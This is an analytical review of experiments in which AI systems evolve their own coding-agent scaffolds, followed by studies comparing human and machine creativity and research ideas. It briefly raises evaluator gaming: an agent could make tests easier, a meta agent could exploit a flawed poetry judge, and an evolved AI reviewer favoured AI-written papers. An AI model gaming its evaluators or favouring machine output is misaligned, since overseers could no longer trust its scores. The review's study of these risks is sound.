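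Useful changes to real AI systems rarely come with proofs that they will help. Even a change that seems helpful, such as giving a coding agent a tool for running tests, may confuse the model that has to use it, so the practical way to find out whether it helps is to try it.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that improves a coding agent, testing changes by experiment instead of requiring proof that they help. The system edits the agent's scaffold, the program that supplies the language model with tools and instructions, but doesn't change the model itself. The starting agent used the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files.

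Each round goes as follows:

1. A selection rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It picks at random but favors agents that score well and have few children.
2. A procedure that the researchers wrote by hand analyzes the parent's test logs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes its child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the benchmarks the best agents go on to a total of 200.
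5. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems from open-source Python projects, and a solution counts if it passes hidden tests. Polyglot has smaller exercises in several programming languages. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

The best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 percent for the starting agent. The score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the Polyglot tasks used during the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark. The full benchmark gives the better estimate, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favors agents that scored well by chance.

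Most of the changes were practical. The agents learned to view a few lines instead of a whole file, to replace a particular piece of text, to try a task several times, and to have a second model choose the best attempt. The details of these changes mattered a great deal. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, a secondary analysis of the published results, point to two agents that tried to add finer editing, one of which scored 23.3 percent and the other 40.5 percent.

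The improvements also helped models that played no part in the search. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the starting score, while the one evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, reaching 24.5 percent.

Zhang and colleagues found that their best agents matched or beat open-source agents that people had designed, but still trailed the best commercial ones. So a machine can design a better coding agent than the one it started as, and do it about as well as some human teams.

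### How much the recursion added

A design loop that improves coding agents is not necessarily recursive. It could use the same unchanged designer in every round, as an engineer does when improving a bracket. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with a component missing. Li and colleagues put the scores together:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
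| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Parents chosen greedily by score | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% |

When the starting agent made every change, the loop still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so more than half of the improvement came from an ordinary design loop. Letting the improved agents make the changes added the other 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot, where 10 points is five tasks. Recursion made a real contribution, but a much smaller one than a reader would infer from the headline scores.

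There is also more direct evidence that the improved agents were better at changing themselves. On SWE-bench, 51.3 percent of the child agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the starting agent made every change.

The archive mattered even more than the recursion. Without the archive, each new agent had to build on the latest one, so one bad change made every later improvement harder. The full system could return to an older agent or keep building on a temporarily worse one. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents.

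### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent which solves more coding tasks is also better at improving itself. This resembles Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. For each agent in the finished search, they compared the score that had guided the search with the best score among that agent's descendants. The correlation for the Darwin Gödel Machine was only 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, so an agent that is good at coding can still produce disappointing successors.

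The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks parents by the combined results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent X solves 6 of 10 tasks and each of its two children solves 2 of 10, for a total of 10 of 30, or 33 percent. Agent Y solves 4 of 10 and each of its two children solves 6 of 10, for a total of 16 of 30, or 53 percent. The system favors Y, even though X has the higher individual score. This combined measure had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's score on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Both figures exclude results that would have made the comparison circular.

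The better predictor led to only slightly better agents. Both systems started at 40 percent on the 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 percent and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 percent, a difference of two tasks. The reduction in computing time was clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using about 42 percent as many processor hours as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Wang and colleagues then ran a longer search on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and compared the resulting agent with SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, their percentages correspond to 83 tasks solved by the evolved agent, 82 by SWE-agent with the same language model, and 72 by the initial agent. The evolved agent therefore matched a strong human design but did not clearly surpass it. SWE-agent may also have been at a disadvantage, because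 the researchers had replaced the model in its leading version with a smaller one.

Scores have risen a lot since then. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) presents a system that compares how agents from different branches of the archive handled the same task. It reached 78.3 percent on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3 percent on Polyglot, according to the summary in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). But it used a newer language model, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the rise came from better self-improvement.

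### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the hand-written procedure that proposes new features never changes. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts: a task agent that does the work, such as grading a proof, and a meta agent that edits the program, including its own code. At the start, the meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code.

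The paper first appeared in March 2026, and its November revision reports these median scores from five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (full Polyglot) | 0.084 | 0.267 | 0.307, Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.630, reviewer designed by people |
| Designing rewards for a robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348, standard reward |
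| Grading Olympiad mathematics | 0.0 | 0.610 | 0.670, grader designed by people |

Two of the gains look larger than they are because the starting agent scored zero on paper review and mathematics grading. It scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from fixing the format. Random guessing would get about half of the paper decisions right, so 0.710 is a moderate success. Its confidence interval runs from 0.590 to 0.750, which includes the human-designed reviewer's score.

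The robot task is the closest of the four to engineering design. The agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. During the search, agents wrote rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write a new reward for getting the robot's body as high as possible. The evolved agents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump. Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to the task by hand often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall.

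Overall, though, the hyperagents' lead over that adapted version was not statistically significant on either paper review or robot rewards. They did as well without customization as a system that people had customized for each task. When Zhang and colleagues kept the meta agent fixed, the scores fell to 0.0 on paper review and 0.213 on robot rewards, so an editable meta agent mattered more here than self-improvement had in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

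### Which part of the improvement transfers

A meta agent that has become better at improving programs should be able to help with a task it has never seen. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and gave them a new task, grading mathematics. They kept the meta agent fixed and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better task agent. They then measured the gain in test score from the first task agent to the best new one.

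The original meta agent had a median gain of 0.0, while the evolved hyperagents gained 0.630. The researchers then moved each of the two evolved parts separately. The meta agent alone gave a gain of 0.620, almost as much as the full hyperagents, while the task agent alone gave 0.100, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.560. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing when moved in the same way.

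The meta agents had written good working practices into their own code, and these seem to be what transferred. The agents recorded each version's scores, checked whether recent versions were doing better than older ones, and saved notes for later rounds. In one note, a meta agent wrote that version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but rejected too many, and that the next step should combine its strengths with those of the more balanced version 64. According to a later note, a change had overcorrected, and the resulting agent accepted 94 percent of papers and was right only 52 percent of the time.

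This is the best evidence in these experiments for recursive improvement that isn't tied to one task. Its practical value was smaller than the gain of 0.630 suggests, because that gain is again measured from an agent that used the wrong answer format. When the researchers let everything evolve for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience on other tasks reached 0.640 on mathematics grading and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. The experience gave hyperagents a head start but did not clearly raise their final scores.

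Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. In the growth model, acceleration would require each generation to improve faster than the one before. Researchers could measure this by applying the transfer test to a series of meta agents from the same run, but Zhang and colleagues compared only the original meta agent with later ones. Test scores are also a poor way to detect an explosion, since they can't rise above 100 percent.

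### Evolved optimizers

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to optimizers, which are algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem, such as the lightest bracket that will hold a load. A task agent edits the optimizer's code, while a hyper agent rewrites the instructions for both the task agent and itself.

Yu and colleagues scored each optimizer by the fraction of the distance it covered from its starting value to the best possible value. Across 16 test functions, the evolved optimizer averaged 0.967 and the best method designed by people averaged 0.894. That is a rise of about 8 percent, and it closes about two-thirds of the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1. Yu and colleagues report a 121.7 percent improvement, a figure that compares the two methods' leads over the weakest method tested.

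Much of the advantage came from a few hard functions. On one, the best earlier method scored 0.59 and the evolved optimizer scored 0.92. On several others, an optimizer designed by people did slightly better. The search also seems to have used scores on test functions to guide its choices, which may have inflated the final result. Yu and colleagues then tried the optimizer on four other sets of problems, including route planning for drones, and concluded that it does not overfit easily.

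Progress in the logged run was uneven. At step 4, the hyper agent told the task agent to replace the optimizer's basic search method, and the score rose from 0.877 to 0.920. Several later attempts left the score unchanged or lowered it. At step 63, the hyper agent suggested combining local search with other known kinds of optimizer and giving the learning part information about the search's progress, and the score rose from 0.918 to 0.971. The second large gain took far longer than the first, but one run with a maximum score of 1 is weak evidence about the long-term trend.

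### What people kept fixed

In all four systems the researchers chose the language model and did not change it during a run. The agents changed how they used the model without adding to what it had learned. Zhang and colleagues hoped agents would eventually rewrite the programs that train their models, but left this for later because training is expensive. Other methods do change the model. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SEAL, in which a model writes its own training material and earns a reward if training on it improves its performance.

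People also wrote the tests and the rules for choosing parents. In the main Hyperagents experiments, the researchers kept parent selection fixed to isolate the effect of the agents' changes to themselves. An appendix reports early attempts to let the agents edit the selection rule too, though the agents still did not decide what counted as success.

Fixed tests make these experiments easier to trust, because an agent can't raise its score by making the test easier. They also limit what the experiments can show about Good's chain. In his argument, machines take over the whole job of designing better machines, including finding out whether a new machine is better, but in these experiments people had already decided how to judge that when they chose the tests.

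In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) went further and let the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. During each stage of the search, one evaluator scores all the agents while others compete to replace it. A new evaluator takes over only if it does better on a fixed set of judgments with known correct answers, such as people's decisions to accept or reject papers. The system then discards scores that depended on the old evaluator, because mixing scores from two standards would make them meaningless.

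On a programming benchmark, this approach solved 82.1 percent of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0 percent for a similar system with fixed evaluators. The programming tasks already had tests, so the evolving evaluator only supplemented them. Iacob and colleagues also tried writing scientific papers, for which no such tests exist. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 percent of the papers from the best evolved writer and 21.8 percent from the writer that had evolved under a fixed evaluator. With about the same amount of computing, the figure was 38.8 percent.

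The quality of the accepted papers is hard to judge. One AI reviewer accepted 5 percent of the best writer's papers, another accepted 86 percent, and no person reviewed any of them. One evolved reviewer also accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times its rate for papers by people. The researchers corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. That removes a bias in favor of machines, but a stricter reviewer still may not recognize a good new idea.

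### What poetry shows about the chain

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues explain why success in coding might not carry over to other fields. They observe that an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at modifying its own code. A coding agent uses the same skill for its task and for modifying itself, so each gain on the task may help it make the next improvement. An agent that designs chairs would need a separate skill to modify its own code.

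Good's chain of machines designing better machines applies most directly to software and AI design. A system that designs excellent chairs is not necessarily better at building systems that design chairs, and the coding experiments provide little evidence about whether it would be. Improvements in coding may not carry over to other creative work either. More precise file editing helps a coding agent fix programs but has no obvious use in choosing the last line of a poem.

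Hyperagents can avoid this problem because their meta agent can improve separately from the task agent. The transfer test supports this idea, since keeping records and learning from failed changes could help a system improve at almost anything. A meta agent that does both could keep the poems that scored well, work out what they had in common and rewrite the task agent's instructions.

But it would need a way to score the poems. All four Hyperagents tasks had an answer key or a simulator. Even paper review had a key, made up of decisions that conferences had already made. Predicting those decisions is a much narrower skill than writing a paper worth accepting. And if the poetry judge had a flaw, a better meta agent would exploit it more efficiently.

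The fixed language model is probably another limit on poetry. A coding agent can make up for its model's weaknesses by running programs and reading the errors. Poems don't produce error messages, so their quality depends more on what the model learned in training. Better instructions and more attempts would probably help, but these experiments give no reason to expect great poems from a model that writes mediocre ones.

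### Whether anyone measured originality

The main results in these papers all measure usefulness: how many tasks an agent solved, how often it agreed with people, how well a robot moved, or how close an optimizer came to the best value. None of them directly measures originality. The acceptance rates in the Red Queen experiments may partly reflect it, since reviewers often care about originality, but the researchers did not score it separately.

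The Hyperagents selection rule includes what the paper calls a novelty bonus, which depends only on how many working children an agent has. An agent with n such children gets a bonus of 1 / (1 + n), which the rule multiplies by a number between 0 and 1 based on performance. Suppose the three best agents average 0.5. An agent that scores 0.5 and has no children gets a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. One that scores 0.6 and has four children gets 0.73 × 0.2, or about 0.15, so the weaker agent is more than three times as likely to become a parent. The bonus therefore makes the search more likely to try agents with few children. But an exact copy of an existing agent would also get the full bonus if it had no children.

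Yu and colleagues came closer with a hyper agent that, within the first quarter of the search, tried to define what makes an optimizer structurally new and told the task agent not to waste time on minor edits. It later instructed itself to look for novel designs. These instructions affected which ideas the agents tried, but the score measured only performance, and nobody checked whether the resulting designs met the hyper agent's definition.

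Much of what the agents found appears to have been known already. Zhang and colleagues call persistent memory an innovation of the hyperagents, but *Darwin Gödel Machine* lists memory among the components that people had built into agents by hand. The successful change at step 4 of the optimizer search produced something similar to SHADE, an optimizer from 2013. In Boden's terms, these inventions were P-creative, because the system had not started with them, but not H-creative.

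The final optimizer is more likely to be historically new. It did much better than the earlier methods on problems they handled badly, so it is probably not a copy of one of them. It seems to be mainly a combination of known techniques, which would make it an example of combinational creativity. To establish more than that, researchers would have to compare its code with that of earlier optimizers and ask specialists whether they would have expected the design.

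## Experiments comparing people and machines at design and idea generation

Many experiments give people and machines the same creative task and compare the originality and usefulness of what they produce. Most use ordinary language models and short tests, such as thinking up uses for a brick. The machines don't improve themselves, so the results show only how machines compare with people before any self-improvement begins.

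### Average scores

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. The studies contained 100 comparisons between ideas by AI alone and ideas by people alone. Each result was expressed as Hedges' g, the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. If g is 0.5 in AI's favor, the average AI idea beats about 69 percent of human ideas. The pooled g was −0.05, which is almost no difference.

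This tie averages large wins and large losses. AI did much better than people at listing uses for an object (g = 0.86) and at imagining the consequences of improbable events, such as people being able to fly (1.22). It did much worse at creative writing (−0.72). It led laypeople by 0.92 and trailed academics by 0.22. The researchers estimate that the true gap varies between experiments with a standard deviation of about 1, so a new experiment could easily favor either side by a wide margin.

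The pooled figure is also fragile. A single publication supplied 52 of the 100 comparisons. The results were skewed in a way that can indicate unpublished studies, and a standard correction for this changed the tie to a lead of 0.36 for AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2025), in *Generative AI has not yet surpassed humans in creative idea generation*, found no such bias in 17 studies with 115 effect sizes, and they also found a small lead for AI that could be due to chance. Their initial finding that AI's ideas were more original depended on a few studies with very large effects.

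Both analyses stop in early 2025 and rely heavily on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. GPT-4 did better than the other models in Holzner's data, so the averages probably understate what current models would score on the same tests. The human lead in creative writing may also be smaller now, at least against specially trained models, since expert readers have preferred passages by models trained on an author's work to passages by trained writers.

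### Against the best people

Good's argument depends on machines outdoing the best people, so matching the average person is too low a standard. The largest study comparing people and machines is *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026). It gave the Divergent Association Task, in which test-takers list ten words that are as unrelated as possible and a program scores the distances between them, to 100,000 people and to models released up to June 2025. Several models beat the average person, but none reached the average of the top half of people, let alone the top tenth.

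That comparison somewhat favors people. The researchers chose the top half of people by their scores on this same test, so the group includes some who happened to write an unusually good list. They did not similarly select the best half of any model's 500 lists. The gap was also modest for GPT-4 at its highest temperature setting. Its average score was higher than those of 72 percent of people, whereas the average of the top half of a bell curve is at about the 79th percentile.

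*A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* used the same test and also found that people scored higher than models at the top of the range. On average, models were no more creative than diverse samples of people. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) put that study's sample at 9,198 people and 215,542 model responses.

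Larger models do better at the word test, but the gain shrinks as models grow. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, tested 35 models, the largest with 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Ten times as many parameters went with a score about 1.5 points higher, roughly a quarter of the standard deviation among the 26,585 people they tested. Gains from size also diminished on a second task, writing film plots. These results concern only size, and developers have other ways to improve a model, including the training methods that come after imitation.

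On the Alternate Uses task, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) found that all 14 models they tested beat the average person, but only 0.28 percent of the models' answers reached the level of the top 10 percent of people. Both results can be true if the models' answers are decent and vary little in quality. For example, if people's scores follow a bell curve and the models average 0.3 standard deviations higher, the models' scores would have to vary about a third as much as people's for only 0.28 percent to reach the human top tenth.

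A rate of 0.28 percent is about one answer in 360. A machine can produce 360 answers in minutes, so in a design loop it might still come up with an excellent one, provided that the evaluator can find it and the machine doesn't keep repeating its other answers.

The quality of people's best ideas also depends on the instructions and time they are given. An earlier study had found that AI outperformed people on the Alternate Uses task, both on average and when comparing each side's best ideas. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* repeated that study, then tested a version with instructions and a time allowance that the researchers considered fairer to people. AI still led on average, but its lead on best ideas was no longer statistically significant. People who stop after two minutes may not have reached a good idea yet.

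### Web pages by fifteen models and by people

Design Creativity Bench, published by Rusia and colleagues in October 2026, tested design more directly than word-list tasks do. Models and human designers made web pages from the same briefs. The researchers wrote 80 tasks, such as a page for completing a mortgage application, and set each one in two industries, which gave 160 briefs. Fifteen models from ten companies each designed a page for every brief, producing 2,400 machine designs. The briefs fixed some of the content but left the layout and style open.

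To compare two pages, a program cuts each into segments, such as a navigation bar or a table, and pairs each segment with its closest counterpart on the other page. Segments with no good counterpart stay unmatched. Segments that are large or visible without scrolling count for more. Suppose two pages each have three equally important segments, and two of them match with a similarity of 0.9 while the third matches nothing. The layout similarity is then (0.9 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.6. Layout makes up 90 percent of the final score and color 10 percent, so if the colors are identical, the overall similarity is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. The pages' distinctiveness is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

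The researchers tested the score on 100 labeled pairs. They also showed three reviewers 100 cases, each with two pairs of pages, and asked which pair was more alike. The reviewers gave a clear verdict in 80 cases, and the score matched 82.5 percent of those verdicts. Any two reviewers agreed with each other 85 percent of the time, so the score did nearly as well as a person. The 82.5 percent figure is slightly inflated because the researchers had used these cases to choose among scoring methods.

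This benchmark measures originality by how much a model's page differs, on average, from other companies' pages for the same brief. It measures creative range by how much a model's two pages for the same task in two industries differ from each other.

| | Average of 15 models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.592 | 0.646 (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.764 |
| Creative range | 0.581 | 0.634 (GLM-5.3) | 0.902 |
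| Criteria of the brief met | 97.2% | 99.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 98.0% |

The best models slightly outdid people on usefulness, as far as a checklist can measure it. Models most often failed a criterion because a page lacked a control that the brief required or contained sample figures that didn't add up. All 15 models scored well below people on both measures of variety.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest originality and the narrowest range, at 0.472. Originality compares a designer's pages with other designers' pages, while range compares the designer's own pages with each other. If only one designer puts a wide dark sidebar and oversized headings on everything, that designer's pages will differ from everyone else's, but the pages for a clinic and a bank will look much the same. Two other OpenAI models had the next narrowest ranges. Across all 15 models, however, the two rankings were practically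 unrelated, and three models scored above average on both.

### What the human figures compare

The human figures in the table are less comparable with the machines' than they look. For originality, Rusia and colleagues measured how far each human page was from the models' pages, but they did not compare human designers with one another on the same brief. Distance is the same in both directions, so a figure of 0.764 also means that the models' pages were that far from the human ones. If fifteen architects from one school and one machine designed a house for the same client, and the architects' houses resembled one another, the machine would get the highest originality score whether its house was brilliant or absurd. The benchmark shows that the models' pages resemble one another more than they resemble people's, but it doesn't show that people's pages vary among themselves.

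The gap in creative range has a similar problem. Several designers made the human pages, and the benchmark does not measure how much each designer repeats their own work. If different people designed the two pages in a pair, the figure of 0.902 compares two designers with one model working twice. The human pages for two versions of the same task differed more than a typical model's pages for two unrelated tasks, which scored 0.811.

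The designers also adapted existing work from public libraries such as Behance, as designers often do, so each human page may have started from a different reference, while the models had only the brief. The models ran at their default sampling settings and were not asked for unusual designs. A further experiment could give a model a different, randomly chosen reference for each brief. If that closed most of the gap, the human advantage would be partly due to the designers' starting material.

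A design can also be original without being good. In an extended ranking of 18 more models, Seed 1.6 Flash scored 0.810 for originality, higher than people did, but met only 73.7 percent of the criteria. A page can easily differ from the others because it leaves out half of what the client wanted. Rusia and colleagues, who work for a company that sells design tools, guard against this by giving appropriateness half the weight in their overall score. People scored 92.3 overall and the best model 65.5, but that lead comes entirely from the variety measures, which have all the problems just described.

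### Whether people's unusual ideas are worth having

The word tests show a cruder version of the same contrast between single answers and whole sets. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues report that one version of GPT-4 included "ocean" in more than 90 percent of its lists, while people's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4 percent of theirs.

Models' answers may be becoming more alike. Patel and colleagues gave the same prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and measured the distance between answers from different companies' models. On the Alternate Uses task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On ordinary open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

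Embedding distances can rate answers to the same prompt as similar even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, between 20 and 32 percent of pairs of answers with different ideas exceeded the similarity threshold that earlier researchers had taken as a sign of convergence. A trend over time is less affected by this problem because the prompts stayed the same. But Patel's team compared whole lists of uses, so models that had only adopted the same format and length would also seem to have converged.

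Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, tested whether the ideas that models leave out are bad ones, in which case the sameness of the models' ideas would matter little. They used college admissions essays, uses for objects and solutions to a personal problem. They grouped similar answers into clusters and gave an answer a high score if it lay far from every cluster or fell between several. For a brick, building something is a crowded cluster, and grinding the brick up to make a dye is far from it. Human answers scored between 1.0 and 1.3 standard deviations higher than those of GPT-5-mini. When the researchers replaced that model with a pool of 66 models, the gap on the brick task was 1.5 standard deviations.

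Next they looked only at the human answers and asked whether those furthest from anything the AI wrote were worse. These answers were at least about as good on all nine outcomes. Admissions essays one standard deviation further from the AI's scored 0.33 standard deviations higher for creativity, and their writers later had slightly better college grades. Unusual solutions to the personal problem were rated higher for originality and about the same for quality. So the models fail to produce some ideas that are as good as the ones they do produce, though there is little sign that the missing ideas are more useful.

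Moon's team also found that scoring answers one at a time can mislead. People's answers got clearly higher creativity scores when they introduced new ideas, but this link was weak or absent for AI answers, and slightly negative when the task was to think of uses for objects. A model can put a familiar idea in new words and get a high score from an automatic scorer. When studies find that AI matches people on average originality, the models' scores may therefore reflect their wording.

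### People with an AI partner

Many experiments test whether AI helps people, not whether it can replace them. People with AI help usually do better than people working alone. Holzner and colleagues put the gain at 0.27 standard deviations overall and 0.74 for product ideas, though the second estimate is very uncertain. In their data, laypeople benefited most, while academics and business people showed no measurable gain. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, which covers 44 studies, also reports a gain.

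The drawback of using generative AI is less variety across users. Holzner's estimate of the loss was large, 0.86, but came from only six comparisons. *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026) uses 61 comparisons and reports a smaller loss, 0.33, which is probably more accurate.

Comparing a person who has a partner with a person working alone is a poor test of the partner, since any partner might help. Researchers at Penn State therefore randomly assigned people to work with another person or with GPT-4o, making 68 human pairs and 72 human–AI pairs. Partners took turns listing uses for objects and writing short stories. The preprint *Creative or Uncreative Partner* and an interview by McAuliffe (2026) in *Q&A* describe the results.

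The pairs with AI produced about 12 uses per object, compared with 10 for the human pairs. Their initial lead in originality disappeared once the researchers corrected for the length of the ideas, which averaged about 13 words for the AI and about three for people. The human pairs' ideas were more varied. Variety increased during the session in both groups, but more steadily and by a larger amount in the human pairs. People's own ideas were also less varied when their partner was an AI. The researchers suspect that these people were less engaged, but the experiment didn't test this.

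GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger or less talkative AI partner might do better. But other research gives the finding some support. In an experiment with 202 students in Germany, human pairs were more original than people working with AI, according to PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds*. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How human-AI interaction becomes more creative* (2025) describes research in which people and AI did not become more creative over many rounds unless they had instructions on developing ideas together.

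Groups may work differently from pairs. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups that mixed people and AI agents did better than groups of only people or only AI agents, and their guesses stayed varied. Mixing different AI systems gave part of the same benefit. If people help by adding variety, the easiest way for machines to catch up may be to use several different models instead of one.

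### Judging and repairing interfaces

Most comparisons test what machines propose, not how well they judge designs. *AUV-BENCH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on both, using 1,395 web pages and ratings from 44 professional designers. The leading models' scores for pages correlated moderately with the designers' (0.50 to 0.57).

For a harder test, the researchers damaged pages in controlled ways, such as by disrupting the spacing or typography. Each model saw the original and the damaged version and had to pick the damaged one, name the kind of flaw and mark where it was. The best model picked the right page 91 percent of the time but got all three parts right in only 24.7 percent of the 660 cases. A single extra or missing mark counted as failure. No designers took the test, so nobody knows how far below people this is.

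The same model did much better at repairs, fixing 75.6 percent of the damaged pages without breaking anything else. Models often fixed a page after misdiagnosing it. Two of them did almost as well without a picture of the page, using only its code and a diagnosis, so part of this skill is noticing irregular code. A third model's success rate fell by more than half without the picture.

A more worrying result for a design loop is that two models Deng's team examined gave the damaged page the same overall score as the original more than 80 percent of the time. A loop that relies on such a judge can't keep small improvements because the scores don't reflect them. This may be why extra chances to revise didn't help. GPT-5.4 rated the leading models' own pages between 2.8 and 3.2 out of 5, after an adjustment to match the designers' ratings. When the models had a coding tool that let them edit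 and try again, their pages scored between 3.0 and 3.1. There is no score for pages that professional designers made from the same requirements.

### Short tasks and untested designs

Controlled comparisons are good evidence about first proposals because they give both sides the same brief and can hide from the judges who made what. But almost everything that makes engineering design hard comes later. Participants spent only minutes on most of these tasks, and nobody tested ideas such as grinding up a brick to make dye. The web pages did run in a browser, but the benchmarks did not record whether people could use them for tasks such as applying for a mortgage.

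Another weakness is that many of the raters in Holzner's collection had no special expertise. Psychology students in the milk-frother study were much better at recognizing novelty than quality. Such raters can give high scores to a clever-sounding idea that would never work, which may favor fluent machines. The collection also has hardly any engineering concepts. Its task types include new products and business concepts but not engineering, and business-oriented tasks of every kind made up less than 15 percent of the comparisons.

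A closer test of engineering design would use the shelf bracket again. People and machines would get the same load requirement, test rig and number of trials, and the lightest bracket that held the load would win. The quality of the average proposal would matter much less than in these experiments, because only the best one would count. Machines that kept proposing near-copies would waste most of their trials, though they could try many more brackets if the limit were time instead of trials.

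## Experiments comparing people and machines at research ideas

Every improvement to an AI system starts as an idea for a change, such as a new way of training it. Agents can already write much of the code and run many of the experiments, but that work is wasted if the idea is bad. Coming up with the idea is the creative part of designing the next machine, and in Good's chain the machines have to do it themselves. AI laboratories still leave little of the planning to agents. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* that good ideas from AI could improve the leading models and so make recursive self-improvement possible. They also think a shortage of effective ideas is what holds automated research back.

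### Rating ideas on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large comparison of a machine with expert researchers. The Stanford team asked 49 language-processing researchers to write one project proposal each within ten days. All the proposals were about prompting, or finding better ways to instruct a language model. Prompting projects need few resources, and the team already planned to have people carry them out. Each writer received $300, and the five best ideas earned another $1,000.

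The machine was an agent built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It looked up relevant papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. For every human idea, the study included a machine idea on the same topic. The people and the agent followed the same instructions and template, and a language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small test of this rewriting, experts identified the source correctly half the time, no better than guessing.

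The 79 expert reviewers, who didn't know who had written what, gave the machine's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. This difference was statistically significant in three tests. The machine's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but both differences could be due to chance.

The experts had probably not submitted their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43 percent of ideas they had worked on, so it was close to their usual standard. The machine's entries were selected as the best of thousands of candidates. Being able to generate so many candidates is an advantage of machines, but a limited one, since only about 200 of each 4,000 ideas were distinct.

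The reviews were also unreliable. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed on which ideas ranked near the top or bottom 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Reviewers of finished papers at two AI conferences agreed 66 and 72 percent of the time. An idea's overall score correlated strongly with how exciting reviewers found it (0.85) but barely with how feasible they thought it was (0.10). Language models were even worse judges, reaching at most 53 percent agreement. However, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models can be trained to predict which of two ideas will do better on a benchmark.

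### Carrying the ideas out

A proposal can sound new and exciting and still fail when somebody tries it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 other researchers carry out ideas from the earlier study to find out how often this happened. Each researcher chose some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them without knowing its source. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got a machine idea. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper about the results. Fifty-eight experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

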